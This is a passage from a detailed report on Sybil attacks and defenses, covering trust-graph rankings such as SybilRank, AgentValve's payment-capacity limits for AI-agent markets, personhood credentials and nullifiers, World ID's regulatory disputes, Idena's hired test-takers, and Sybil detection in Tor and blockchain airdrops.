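Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for such a company in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. SybilRank starts with trust on accounts that staff have checked, spreads it for about $\log n$ steps as in the ten-person example, and divides each account's trust by its number of friends. In the example, every honest person would end up with more than 4% of the trust per friend and every Sybil identity with less than 1%. If attack edges fall at random and the honest region mixes quickly,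 at most $O(\log n)$ Sybil identities per attack edge rank above honest users.

SybilRank's developers tested it on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, which had 11 million accounts in August 2011. To avoid penalizing separate communities, they looked for trusted starting accounts in each of the 595 communities that an algorithm found. Staff then examined samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake. Checking the lowest 200,000 would take staff about 570 hours and uncover some 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would take 10,300 hours.

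Further up the list, the share of fakes fell quickly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked well. SybilRank saved the inspectors a great deal of time, but the result doesn't show what proportion of fakes it missed, because Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential. Tuenti was also unusually suitable for SybilRank because it admitted people only by invitation, so every fake account had a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake.

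*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined about 650,000 known Sybil accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users. More than 70% had no links to other Sybil accounts. They had befriended real users directly, so they did not form the separate cluster behind a bottleneck that graph-based defenses look for. Renren had caught many of the known accounts because they sent spam, and Sybils that sent less spam may have behaved differently.

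In a sample of 1,000 Sybil and 1,000 ordinary accounts, people accepted 26% of friend requests from the Sybil accounts and 79% of those from ordinary users. An attacker can make up for the lower acceptance rate by sending more requests. Renren required a CAPTCHA from anyone who sent 50 requests in a day, but an account that stopped at 49 would still have gained about 13 friends a day at the 26% rate.

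In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran the attack on Facebook, operating 102 automated accounts for eight weeks in 2011. The accounts had attractive photographs and status updates copied from the web. They sent 8,570 friend requests, of which up to 80% succeeded. People were more willing to accept a stranger who already shared a friend with them, so each success made the next one easier. Facebook blocked only 20% of the accounts, all after users had reported them.

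Later defenses used the behavior of the people fake accounts try to befriend. *Íntegro* (2015) predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a trial at Tuenti, Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which examines how people respond to a new Facebook account's first few friend requests. Both methods rely on human caution, so they would lose accuracy against fakes that people find as convincing as real strangers.

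### Reputation and the copied network

A reputation system gives each participant a score based on how others have rated or dealt with them. The function that computes the scores is symmetric if they depend only on the pattern of links between participants, not on who the participants are. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil identities, but some asymmetric ones do. The theorem excludes trivial functions, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

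In the ten-person example, the attacker, V, starts with a single friend, E, and would probably score poorly. V then creates W, X, Y and Z and links them in the same way as A, B, C and D. The two halves of the network are now mirror images, so a symmetric function must give the attacker's half the same scores as the honest half, with V scoring the same as E and W the same as A.

A trusted starting point, here A, breaks the symmetry. Suppose each link can carry one unit of trust, and an identity's score is the most trust that can flow to it from A. E's score is 4, with one unit arriving directly and one each through B, C and D. V's score is 1 because all the trust it receives must pass through the attack edge, and adding identities behind V can't raise that score.

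A trusted starting point isn't enough by itself. EigenTrust, an earlier system, also relies on trusted participants, but Cao and colleagues showed in simulations that Sybil identities could improve their ranking by linking more densely to each other.

Even a score that nobody can inflate may not protect a per-identity limit. W, X, Y and Z can each receive the same unit that V receives, so each has a score of 1. If a forum gives one vote to everyone with a score of at least 1, the attacker gets five votes, and could get 500 by creating more identities. Yu and colleagues made this objection to earlier reputation defenses, which stopped attackers from raising a rating but let every Sybil identity have that same rating.

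### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Reputation is also a poor deterrent if people can abandon a bad one. Suppose a seller in an online market takes $50 from a buyer and sends nothing. The buyer leaves a bad review, and the seller returns under a new name. If buyers trust new names as much as old ones, the seller can do this repeatedly.

Buyers can protect themselves by treating every newcomer worse, for instance by paying $5 less for each of a new seller's first ten sales. A new name then costs $50 in lost income, which cancels the gain from cheating once. But an honest newcomer loses the same $50, even if nobody cheats. Friedman and Resnick called this the social cost of cheap pseudonyms. As Prost reports, they showed that newcomers must face distrust unless names are free but impossible to replace. They also showed how to build such a system with standard cryptography, but it would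 still need a registrar to make sure that nobody gets a second name.

Recent proposals for AI agents mostly treat new identities as untrusted. *Deliberative Curation* gives new agents the minimum voting weight, bars them from reviewing others' work and sends their contributions for extra scrutiny. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes ranking agents so that a new identity's influence grows over several reporting periods, or faster if it puts down a deposit or proves what software it runs.

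A slow start for new agents, like the waiting periods for shareholders, stops someone from replacing a banned agent immediately, but not from registering a thousand agents well in advance. Preparing those agents takes more resources if each one has to do useful work during the wait, because the attacker can't count one agent's work toward the others.

### AgentValve

Ratings are already very cheap to fake on blockchain markets where AI agents hire one another. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them, and by October 2026 these markets had more than 550,000 registered identities. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study of three blockchains in which more than 98% of feedback records included no proof of payment or link to a task. One top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's score above 90, and it cost between 0.27 and 5.5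 cents to submit. A buyer that relies on such a score could send any amount of money to a fraud.

AgentValve limits how much money honest agents can lose, however many identities the attacker has. Each link has a capacity in money, which is how much one agent will risk on another. It handles a payment as follows:

1. The buyer finds one or more paths of links to the seller with enough free capacity for the whole payment.
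2. The system transfers the money and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the system frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good.

Suppose honest agents have two links into an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10. The attacker can create any number of identities and give the links between them capacities of $1,000, but at any moment honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. The Sybil identities have to divide this $20 capacity among themselves, unlike the score of 1 in the earlier example.

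Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 agents derived from Ethereum transactions. They chose five groups to act as attackers and attached between 1 and 10,000 Sybil identities to each. Two simpler rules, based on the number of good reviews and on reported sales, allowed losses to grow in proportion to the number of identities, up to 10,000 times. Under AgentValve, the possible loss stayed the same. This confirms that the program does what their proof requires, but they kept the attackers' links to honest agents fixed, so the test can't show how hard those links are to get.

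Sellers can gain trust capacity in two ways. A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee for an equal amount of starting capacity, so $100 buys $100 of capacity whether it goes to one identity or is split among a hundred. A seller can also earn capacity through honest work. A seller who completes $1,000 of jobs to the buyers' satisfaction gains $1,000 of capacity, and can then try to defraud those buyers of that amount.

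The limit also applies only at any one moment, so total losses over time can exceed it. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the system frees the capacity and the attacker can use it again. An attacker acting as a buyer can also destroy capacity that others need by complaining falsely about honest sellers. AgentValve limits this damage to a multiple of what the attacker has paid honest agents.

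Trust-based limits also block honest payments. In a sample of 100 payments on the Ethereum-derived network, 44 could not have gone through by any route, and even the most generous settings allowed only 50. On a simulated network with 8,192 agents and many more links, the same settings allowed all of them. A young market would therefore block many honest payments when it most needs new participants.

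### Friends made by software

All of these defenses limit an attacker by the cost of forming relationships rather than the cost of opening accounts. If an attack edge costs $e$ and lets in $s$ Sybil identities, each identity costs about $e/s$ plus the cost of opening its account. The same calculation applies to accounts that share a phone number.

On ordinary social networks, $e$ was low even before AI could hold a conversation. In the COTSI data, a phone code for Meta cost 8 cents on average. If people today accepted strangers as readily as Renren's users did, an account that made 13 friends in a day would cost about 0.6 cents per friend.

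Yu never considered such weak links sufficient, and in 2011 suggested counting only friendships with signs of real trust, such as regular written chats, conversations about personal matters or video calls. Faking these took hours of human work at the time, but Prost notes that generative models have since made plausible text nearly free.

Suppose it takes 200 messages to win someone's trust. A person who earns $3.60 an hour and spends two minutes on each message would cost $24 per friendship. An AI that writes each message for a tenth of a cent would cost 20 cents. Since SybilLimit accepts ten identities per attack edge, the cost per identity would drop from $2.40 to 2 cents. Collecting the 100,000 attack edges needed to outnumber a million honest participants would cost $20,000 instead of $2.4 million. The number of messages and their price are guesses, and some people will refuse to connect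 whatever the messages say. But if AI makes friends much more cheaply than hired people do, the protection falls by the same factor, even though SybilLimit's guaranteed limit on identities per attack edge still holds.

Links backed by money should hold up better. Under AgentValve, an attacker can't gain capacity just by sending a charming message, because a buyer must first pay and approve the result. Buyers also have a reason to be careful, since the attacker's new capacity comes from those who trusted it. The weak point is the buyer's judgment. If the buyer is an AI agent that can be fooled by poor work, the attacker can earn trust with little effort and get paid for it.

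A system could also accept only links between people who have met in person. That would restore much of the effort that AI removes from written conversation, but it would exclude honest people who know nobody in the network.

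## Personhood credentials

Meeting someone in person is good evidence that they are a distinct human being, but few online services can meet their users. A personhood credential lets an issuer do the checking once. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has received only one such credential, or a limited number, from that issuer. The holder can show it to many services without giving a name. The issuer acts as a registrar, so these credentials are not an exception to Douceur's result. They aim to let the issuer limit how many credentials each person gets without letting it track where that person uses them.

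### Two requirements

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements for such a system:

- **Credential limit:** the issuer gives each person at most one credential. It also takes steps against theft and transfer, for example by making credentials expire.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms:** the holder appears at each service under a different pseudonym. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

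An email address meets neither requirement. A national identity number can meet the first but not the second, because every service that asks for it receives the same number.

The limit applies per issuer, so someone who enrolls with five issuers can open five accounts at a service that accepts all five. Adler and colleagues prefer this to a single worldwide issuer, which would have too much power over its users. A few extra accounts per person do little harm compared with thousands.

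The 2024 paper "Personhood credentials" bases its case for these credentials on AI's inability, at the time, to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography.

### How the proof works

The credential is a secret number on the user's phone. A typical system works as follows:

1. **Enrollment.** The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before. An issuer that relies on passports can record that someone has used a passport number without recording which credential they received.
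2. **Keys.** The applicant's phone generates a secret and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of members and never sees the secret.
3. **Proof of membership.** To join a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a secret matching one of the keys on the list. The service learns that this is true, but not which key it is.
4. **Nullifier.** The phone also sends a code derived from the secret and the service's name, and proves that it used the same secret for both.

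If $s$ is the secret and $H$ is a hash function, the code is

$$n = H(s, \text{service}).$$

Suppose Dana joins a forum using a code from her phone. If she tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce the same code, and the forum refuses. A dating site gets a different code. Even if the forum, the dating site and the issuer compare records, they can't match the two codes without her secret. The forum can still ban her by blocking her code, which stops her from coming back under a new name. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to electronic cash, where a similar code exposed anyone who spent the same digital coin twice.

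The proof hides Dana only among the people on the list, so it gives little privacy if the list has 20 names. It also doesn't stop a website from recognizing her browser.

A lost phone is a harder problem because, if the issuer lets Dana replace her lost secret, all her codes change. A banned user could then get back in by claiming to have lost a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire quickly, so that a lost one matters less. But if each renewal creates a new secret, it also ends bans and resets used-up quotas.

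### Rate limits without accounts

A nullifier can also enforce a quota. Suppose a service gives each person 100 free requests a month, as in the earlier example. Each request carries the code

$$n = H(s, \text{service}, \text{month}, k),$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 100. The phone proves that $k$ is in this range without revealing it. A user has 100 different codes for the month, and the 101st request has to repeat one. Opening 100 accounts no longer helps, because they all draw on the same 100 codes. The service can't even tell which requests came from the same person. With $k$ limited to 1, 2 or 3 and no month in the formula, the same method allows three unconnected accounts per person.

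The service has to store the codes until the month ends. If a million people use their full quota, that is 100 million codes of 32 bytes each, or 3.2 gigabytes.

In a decentralized network, two computers might each accept a repeated code before they compare notes. A scheme called a rate-limiting nullifier therefore punishes the repetition afterward by exposing the secret. For each period, the secret $s$ determines a slope $b$, and a message whose hash is $x$ must include the number

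$$y = s + bx.$$

Suppose $s = 7$ and $b = 3$, so the line is $y = 7 + 3x$. A message with $x = 2$ includes the number 13, which doesn't reveal the secret, because many lines pass through one point. If the sender posts a second message in the same period, with $x = 5$, it includes 22. Anyone can now draw the line through the two points and find the secret, 7, which is the line's value at $x = 0$. The network can then expel the sender or take the sender's deposit. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing the secret infeasible.

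### Ways to establish uniqueness

This cryptography limits the use of each secret, but the issuer needs another way to check whether an applicant already has one. The table compares five methods.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Who is left out | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| State identity documents | The state, and whoever checks its documents | About 850 million people without official identification | Billions of people hold documents, but few hold anonymous credentials based on them |
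| Iris scans (World ID) | The makers and operators of the scanner, and those who hold the iris data | People with no scanner nearby, or whose eyes it can't read | More than 12 million people by mid-2025 |
| Simultaneous gatherings | The organizers of each event | People who are ill, working or far away at the time | A few small communities |
| Online tests (Idena) | The designers of the test | People who are offline at the set hour or can't see the puzzles | Over 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months |
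| Vouching | Existing members | People who know no members | Several thousand in the currency network Duniter |

Among the possible bases for a personhood credential, government identity documents reach the most people. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which a phone can read and use in a zero-knowledge proof. But a person with two nationalities may have two passports, and a government can issue passports to a thousand fake people to influence a vote abroad.

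World ID comes from the project World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its scanner, the Orb, is about the size of a bowling ball and photographs the face and irises, according to the news site PPC Land. World turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled.

In 2008, the computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed a way of issuing one credential per person without documents or biometrics. At a "pseudonym party," everyone enters a hall before the doors close at a set time, and each person receives one credential on leaving. Nobody can be in two halls at once, so parties in many cities can form one system if they all close their doors at the same moment. Corrupt organizers could hand out extra credentials, but anyone in the hall can count the people there and compare the total with the number the organizers report.

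Vouching extends the trust networks of the previous section. In Duniter, for example, a newcomer needs certificates from five members. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews such methods and argues that systems based only on signed claims from trusted authorities create no new source of legitimacy. But vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they haven't already registered. Adler and colleagues point out that a person can collect credentials from separate social circles, for instance as Daniel at work and Danny at a climbing club.

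### The duplicate check at scale

A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face makes one comparison. An issuer that uses biometrics has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If $N$ people have enrolled and each comparison wrongly finds a match with probability $p$, the chance that the system wrongly rejects an honest newcomer is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np,$$

as long as $Np$ is small and the errors are independent.

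With a false-match rate of one in a million, which is good enough for a phone, a system with ten million members would find about ten false matches for each newcomer and reject nearly everyone. With a rate of one in a billion, it would reject 1% of newcomers, and it would have turned away about 50,000 honest people while growing to that size ($N^2p/2$, where $N$ is the number of members and $p$ is the false-match rate). To enroll the world's eight billion people and wrongly reject no more than one newcomer in a thousand, a system needs a false-match rate of about one in eight trillion.

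India's national identity system, Aadhaar, records ten fingerprints and scans both irises. In 2012, the agency that runs it reported that the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of applicants as duplicates when it had 84 million people on file. That implies a false-match rate of about one in 150 billion per comparison. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag almost 0.9% of new applicants once it held 1.3 billion people, and would have wrongly flagged nearly six million people by then. The agency could improve its software as the system grew, so this is not an estimate of what happened.

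A stricter standard for matches would reduce these errors, but it would also let more people enroll twice. According to the same report, the agency tested 31,399 known duplicates and missed 11. At that rate, someone trying to enroll twice is unlikely to succeed unless the system allows thousands of attempts.

Staff can review suspected duplicates, as Aadhaar's do. Review is harder for a system that deletes photographs to protect privacy, because people can't tell by looking at two iris codes whether they belong to the same person.

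### Idena's hired humans

The most detailed evidence on what happens after enrollment comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give every person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines its records up to May 2022.

Idena's members all took a test at the same moment, every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each a set of pictures that told a coherent story in only one of two orders. This is Douceur's simultaneous test with human attention as the scarce resource. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that an exceptional person could keep up two accounts, or very rarely three. They found no bots that passed during the period they studied. Bots may be able to pass now, since current models can interpret pictures, and one program could take thousands of tests at once.

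Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts by locking 20% of all rewards in the account. Withdrawing this money destroyed the identity. A seller who kept a copy of the private key could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money, so people had reason not to buy accounts.

Some operators hired people to take the tests instead of buying accounts. Many accounts began sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same time, and altered versions of Idena's software appeared that hid users' private keys from them. One operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would take the tests for pay or recruit others. Another ran over 1,400 paid accounts in Indonesia. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this practice "puppeteering."

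By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and received almost half of the rewards. The three largest had about 19% of accounts. If all 23 had voted together, they would have needed a sixth of the remaining votes for a majority.

The median reward was $14 per test period, for perhaps half an hour of work. An operator who paid the median Russian wage of $2.18 an hour would have spent $1.09 and kept almost $13. Little is known about what operators actually paid. Payments on the blockchain also look the same whether an operator exploits people or runs a cooperative that its members knowingly joined, and some pools were probably cooperatives. One of the three researchers founded Idena and two held its currency, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate the failure.

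In May 2022, Idena switched to rewards that grow less than proportionally with a member's locked money. As with the square-root rule, anyone who can split the same money over several identities earns more, so hiring people to supply identities remains useful.

### The trade in World IDs

World IDs have also been offered for sale. In May 2023, press reports described sellers in China asking about $30 or less for World IDs from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The company acknowledged cases in which one person had an iris scan but the credential went to another person's app. Asking prices don't show how many credentials were sold, and nobody has published a study of this trade as thorough as the one on Idena.

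At a price of $30, World ID would still be a better barrier than a text message, because a phone code costs far less. But that price depends on what a poor person will accept for a credential they have no other use for, so even an Orb that could not be fooled would not change it.

### One body each, one decision-maker for all

A personhood credential establishes that a different person enrolled for each identity, but a per-identity limit requires that a different entity make the decisions for each one. In the notation from the first section, $\pi$ maps each identity to the entity that owns it. If $h$ maps each identity to the person who enrolled, a good issuer keeps $h$ one-to-one. But when one entity hires 500 people to enroll on its behalf, $h$ has 500 different values and $\pi$ has one. Large shareholders used nominees in the same way, and an AI agent that borrows credentials from many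 people would have the same effect.

Unlinkable pseudonyms make credential renting harder to detect. On Idena, payments on a public ledger exposed the operators. But if an operator rents 500 private credentials, each service receives 500 unrelated codes, which is what the cryptography is designed to produce.

The usual remedy is to repeat the check, for instance by requiring a new face scan every month, so that the operator has to pay the holder each time instead of once. If a credential earns the operator $v$ per period, the holder wants $w$ per check and there are $c$ checks per period, renting remains profitable as long as $cw < v$. In Idena, where $v$ was \$14 and $w$ was \$1.09, it would have taken 13 tests per period instead of one to make renting unprofitable. Honest members would then have had to spend six and a half hours per period on tests for the same reward.

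A designer can also lower $v$ by limiting each credential to one account per service. Adler and colleagues warn that if one credential can verify any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts all day and hand them to bots. Under the limit, each hired person can supply only one account per service. That makes farms less profitable but not unprofitable, and Idena already had such a limit.

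Another option is to tie the credential to something the holder wouldn't share, such as the key to their savings. This deters people who understand what they are handing over, but it doesn't help someone whose employer set up the phone and never showed them the key.

### World and the data-protection authorities

World has found business partners more easily than it has satisfied regulators. Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026) reports that its foundation raised the money in July 2026 by selling tokens that buyers can't resell for a year, and that World was extending World ID to Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder. In October, World introduced tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials with checks for a live face, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). These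 deals show that companies want the product, but they don't show how many of their customers use it. Tools for Humanity, which develops World, laid off staff in June, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026).

Colombia imposed one of the harshest measures in October 2025, when its regulator ordered World to stop processing personal data in the country and delete its iris codes. Nearly two million people had registered there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* reports that the order became final on June 18, 2026, when the regulator rejected the companies' appeal.

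Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, had earlier imposed a temporary ban. A national court upheld it because the public's interest in data protection outweighed the company's, according to UODO, the Polish data-protection authority. Tools for Humanity then announced age checks and a way for users to delete their iris codes. The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) reproduces a letter the company sent the agency in January 2026 about its updated operations. The agency replied with a formal warning about possible violations of European data-protection law, and the company postponed its return, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). The agency issued the warning as a preventive measure, without finding that the new system had broken the law.

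Spain's concern with biometrics extends beyond World. The identity company Yoti stopped offering its app there in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine, which it has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Some other countries had lifted their restrictions on World by 2024 (Adler et al., 2024).

Tools for Humanity has changed its design in response to the privacy objections. According to PPC Land, it published the Orb's hardware design so that outsiders can inspect it, gave users custody of their biometric data, and adopted a form of multi-party computation. Several organizations each hold a fragment of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and they can jointly check for a match without any of them seeing an iris code. This protects people if a thief breaks into one organization, but not if enough of the organizations work together. Publishing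 the design also doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows it.

Every design must keep some data for recognizing a returning iris, because the duplicate check depends on it. This conflicts with the right to have one's data deleted. If World erases every trace of a Colombian user's iris, that person can enroll as new at an Orb in another country. World could cancel the old credential when it deletes the data, so that nobody has two at once. But the new credential would come with a new secret, so the user would still escape old bans and get fresh quotas.

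### The European wallet

The European Union is building digital identity on state documents. Its members had until December 24, 2026, to offer a wallet, a phone app that holds digital identity cards, driving licenses and other documents. Only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and the launch was likely in the first half of 2027. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

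A wallet like this could hold a personhood credential, but a digital identity card isn't one. An ordinary digital document has the same signature each time it is used, so services can compare signatures and recognize the holder. The state can prevent this by giving each phone many single-use copies, but because it signed the copies, it could still recognize them if a service passed them on. A personhood credential must keep pseudonyms unlinkable even when the issuer and services cooperate, and only something like a zero-knowledge proof can do that. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

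### Exclusion and the meaning of "optional"

Besides the 850 million people without official identification, many more lack identification that works online. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3 billion. Refugees often lose their documents. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents, making their posts look less credible than those of its supporters.

The designers' main response is to allow several kinds of issuer, so that someone without a passport could use an iris scan or find people to vouch for them. This helps only if services accept the alternatives. A service worried about fraud will prefer the strictest issuers, which are likely to exclude the most people.

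Supporters also stress that enrollment can be optional, as it will be for the European wallet, but credentials may not stay optional. Adler and colleagues themselves argue that once trustworthy users can easily prove that a real person stands behind their AI agent, others will suspect anyone who doesn't. The same reasoning applies to people. If nine in ten members of a forum have verified, readers may treat the rest as probable bots, including refugees who had no way to enroll.

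Bans also become more severe when a person has only one credential. Today, someone suspended by mistake can open a new account. A working nullifier prevents this, so the person stays banned unless the service corrects its error. Adler and colleagues therefore want services to make their rules easy to find and understand, but clear rules don't help someone wrongly accused of breaking them.

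## Finding shared control and discounting copied opinions

An operator who rents 500 personhood credentials can pass every check at registration, but using the identities tends to leave traces, such as payments into one wallet or computers that all restart at the same moment. Investigators can use these traces to group identities that probably share an operator, and then exclude the group or treat it as one participant.

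### Sybil relays in Tor

In *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016), Winter, Ensafi and colleagues searched nine years of archived records for relays that one operator secretly ran as a group. Tor publishes an hourly list of its relays, about 7,000 in early 2016, with their addresses and settings. The researchers' program, sybilhunter, looked for relays that went online and offline at the same times, had similar settings, or kept changing their keys.

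The Tor Project already had a simpler alarm, which goes off when an hourly list contains at least 50 relays with new keys. The median list contains six. When Winter and colleagues ran the alarm on the archive, it went off 47 times, each time for something worth investigating. The largest group they identified, in December 2014, had 4,615 relays in Google's cloud, and the Tor Project removed them within hours. But an attacker who adds 40 relays an hour would normally stay below the threshold. The researchers couldn't tell how many attacks the alarm missed, because nobody has a complete list of attacks.

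Sybilhunter missed a group of relays that redirected visitors from Bitcoin sites to imitations, perhaps to steal their passwords. The group started with two relays in May 2014 and grew slowly until January 2015. The relays had little in common, and the researchers noticed them only because a separate scanner, which visited websites through each relay, kept finding the same tampering. The scanner would have missed them too if the attacker had waited before tampering.

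Similarity can also have an innocent explanation. Tor asks anyone who runs several relays to declare them as a family, and an operator who forgets to do this looks much like one who is hiding the connection on purpose.

### Token giveaways

Blockchain projects often reward early users with free tokens, in giveaways known as airdrops. The tokens go to wallets, so people who expect an airdrop use the service from many wallets at once.

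Before its 2023 airdrop, Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, looked for wallets with a common owner. Unlike the random-walk rankings, its method didn't start from accounts known to be honest. The project's description, *sybil detection*, gives these steps:

1. Remove the wallets of exchanges and similar services, which send money to thousands of unrelated customers.
2. Draw a map that links two wallets whenever one pays the other, and a second map that shows only the first deposit into each wallet and the last withdrawal from it.
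3. Divide the maps into clusters of connected wallets, and split the large clusters further.
4. Look for known patterns, such as more than 20 wallets that pass funds among themselves, a common source of money, or similar activity.

Nansen's *An on-chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* shows part of a group of about 400 wallets that behaved very similarly and sent funds to the same exchange deposit address. Nansen, an analytics company that helped design Arbitrum's airdrop, reports that Arbitrum excluded about 135,000 wallets as Sybils and found 625,143 eligible.

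The Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* describes a milder treatment, in which each suspicious cluster became a single recipient. Merging makes mistakes less harmful, since 21 friends wrongly grouped together still share one allocation. It also makes cheating less risky, because an operator who gets caught still receives about as much as an honest user with one wallet.

Some Sybil wallets probably escaped both treatments. crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks* cites an estimate by the security researcher X-explore that 148,595 Sybil wallets still qualified. If that is right, the search missed more Sybil wallets than it caught, though X-explore also had to infer common ownership from transactions.

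LayerZero, a service that passes messages between blockchains, tried rewarding confessions. In *Addressing Sybil Activity*, Mitch (2024) announced that Sybil operators who reported their own wallets within 14 days could keep 15% of their tokens, while those caught later would get nothing. An operator who stays silent and expects to escape detection with probability $e$ keeps a share $e$ on average, so confessing is the better choice only if $e$ is below 15%. Even so, people confessed to owning more than 100,000 wallets.

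After the deadline, LayerZero published a preliminary list of about 800,000 suspected Sybil wallets, 13% of roughly six million, according to Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*. It then offered informers 10% of the tokens meant for any further Sybil wallets they found. The rules in LayerZero's *sybil report* required at least 20 wallets per report and proof that one person or organization controlled them.

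ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024) says that LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours and stopped taking reports for a day or two. Some users tried to get accusers' accounts removed for false reports, but a new account soon appeared with a new list, so the reporting process was also vulnerable to people creating new identities. LayerZero's chief executive proposed a deposit of about $60 per report.

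In the end, 1.28 million wallets qualified, according to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). The others were not necessarily Sybil identities, because LayerZero's definition of Sybil activity included sending one cent back and forth between blockchains, which a person can do with a single wallet.

Linea, another network built on Ethereum, hired Nansen to check 1,297,203 wallets. Polk reports in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* that the first pass flagged 654,443 of them. Many people have a few wallets for ordinary reasons, so the analysts raised their thresholds to catch mainly groups of about 20 or more, which left 516,960 wallets flagged. An operator with ten wallets might therefore have kept ten shares of the airdrop.

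The higher thresholds spared 137,483 wallets, while appeals cleared only 3,500, according to Rinecker (2025), in *Linea Updates Sybil List After Reviewing Appeals, Removes 3.5K False Positives*. The wallets cleared on appeal were 0.7% of those flagged, but the true error rate may be higher because some honest owners won't have appealed, and it is hard to prove that you don't own somebody else's wallet.

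A third party can also create links between wallets. A post on Linea's forum, *Restoring Justice for Affected Linea Users After the AdsPower Hack*, claims that a hacker emptied many users' wallets in January 2025, that the transfers linked these wallets, and that Linea then blocked them without allowing an appeal. Others in the thread reply that the victims were Sybil operators, since people use AdsPower to manage many accounts. Neither side proves its case, but a thief's withdrawals would create the kind of link that Arbitrum's second map recorded.

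### Why an accurate test can flag many honest people

Suppose 10% of 100,000 wallets are Sybil, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 9,000 Sybil wallets and 4,500 honest ones, so a third of the flagged wallets are honest. In general, if $b$ is the share of wallets that are Sybil, $s$ the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ the share of honest wallets it flags, the honest share of the flagged wallets is

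$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+sb}.$$

The same test does much better or worse when $b$ changes.

| Sybil wallets among 100,000 | Sybil wallets flagged | Honest wallets flagged | Honest share of flagged wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 40,000 | 36,000 | 3,000 | 8% |

A stricter threshold might catch 70% of Sybil wallets and flag 1% of honest ones. With 10,000 Sybil wallets, only 11% of the flagged wallets would be honest, but 3,000 Sybil wallets would go undetected instead of 1,000.

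Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained a program on 193,701 wallets from a giveaway by the exchange Binance, of which 12% were Sybil. Using features such as the time between a wallet's first deposit and its first activity in the giveaway, the program scored above 0.9 on both precision (the share of flagged wallets that are Sybil) and recall (the share of Sybil wallets it flags). If both were exactly 0.9, it would flag about 1.4% of honest wallets. If it had the same error rates in a giveaway where 1% of wallets were Sybil, 60% of the wallets it flagged would be honest.

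The labels used as correct answers in this test are also uncertain. Binance found suspects through clustering and manual analysis and took back their rewards. It then counted suspects as Sybils if they didn't appeal or their appeal failed. If an honest owner didn't appeal, flagging that wallet counts as a success.

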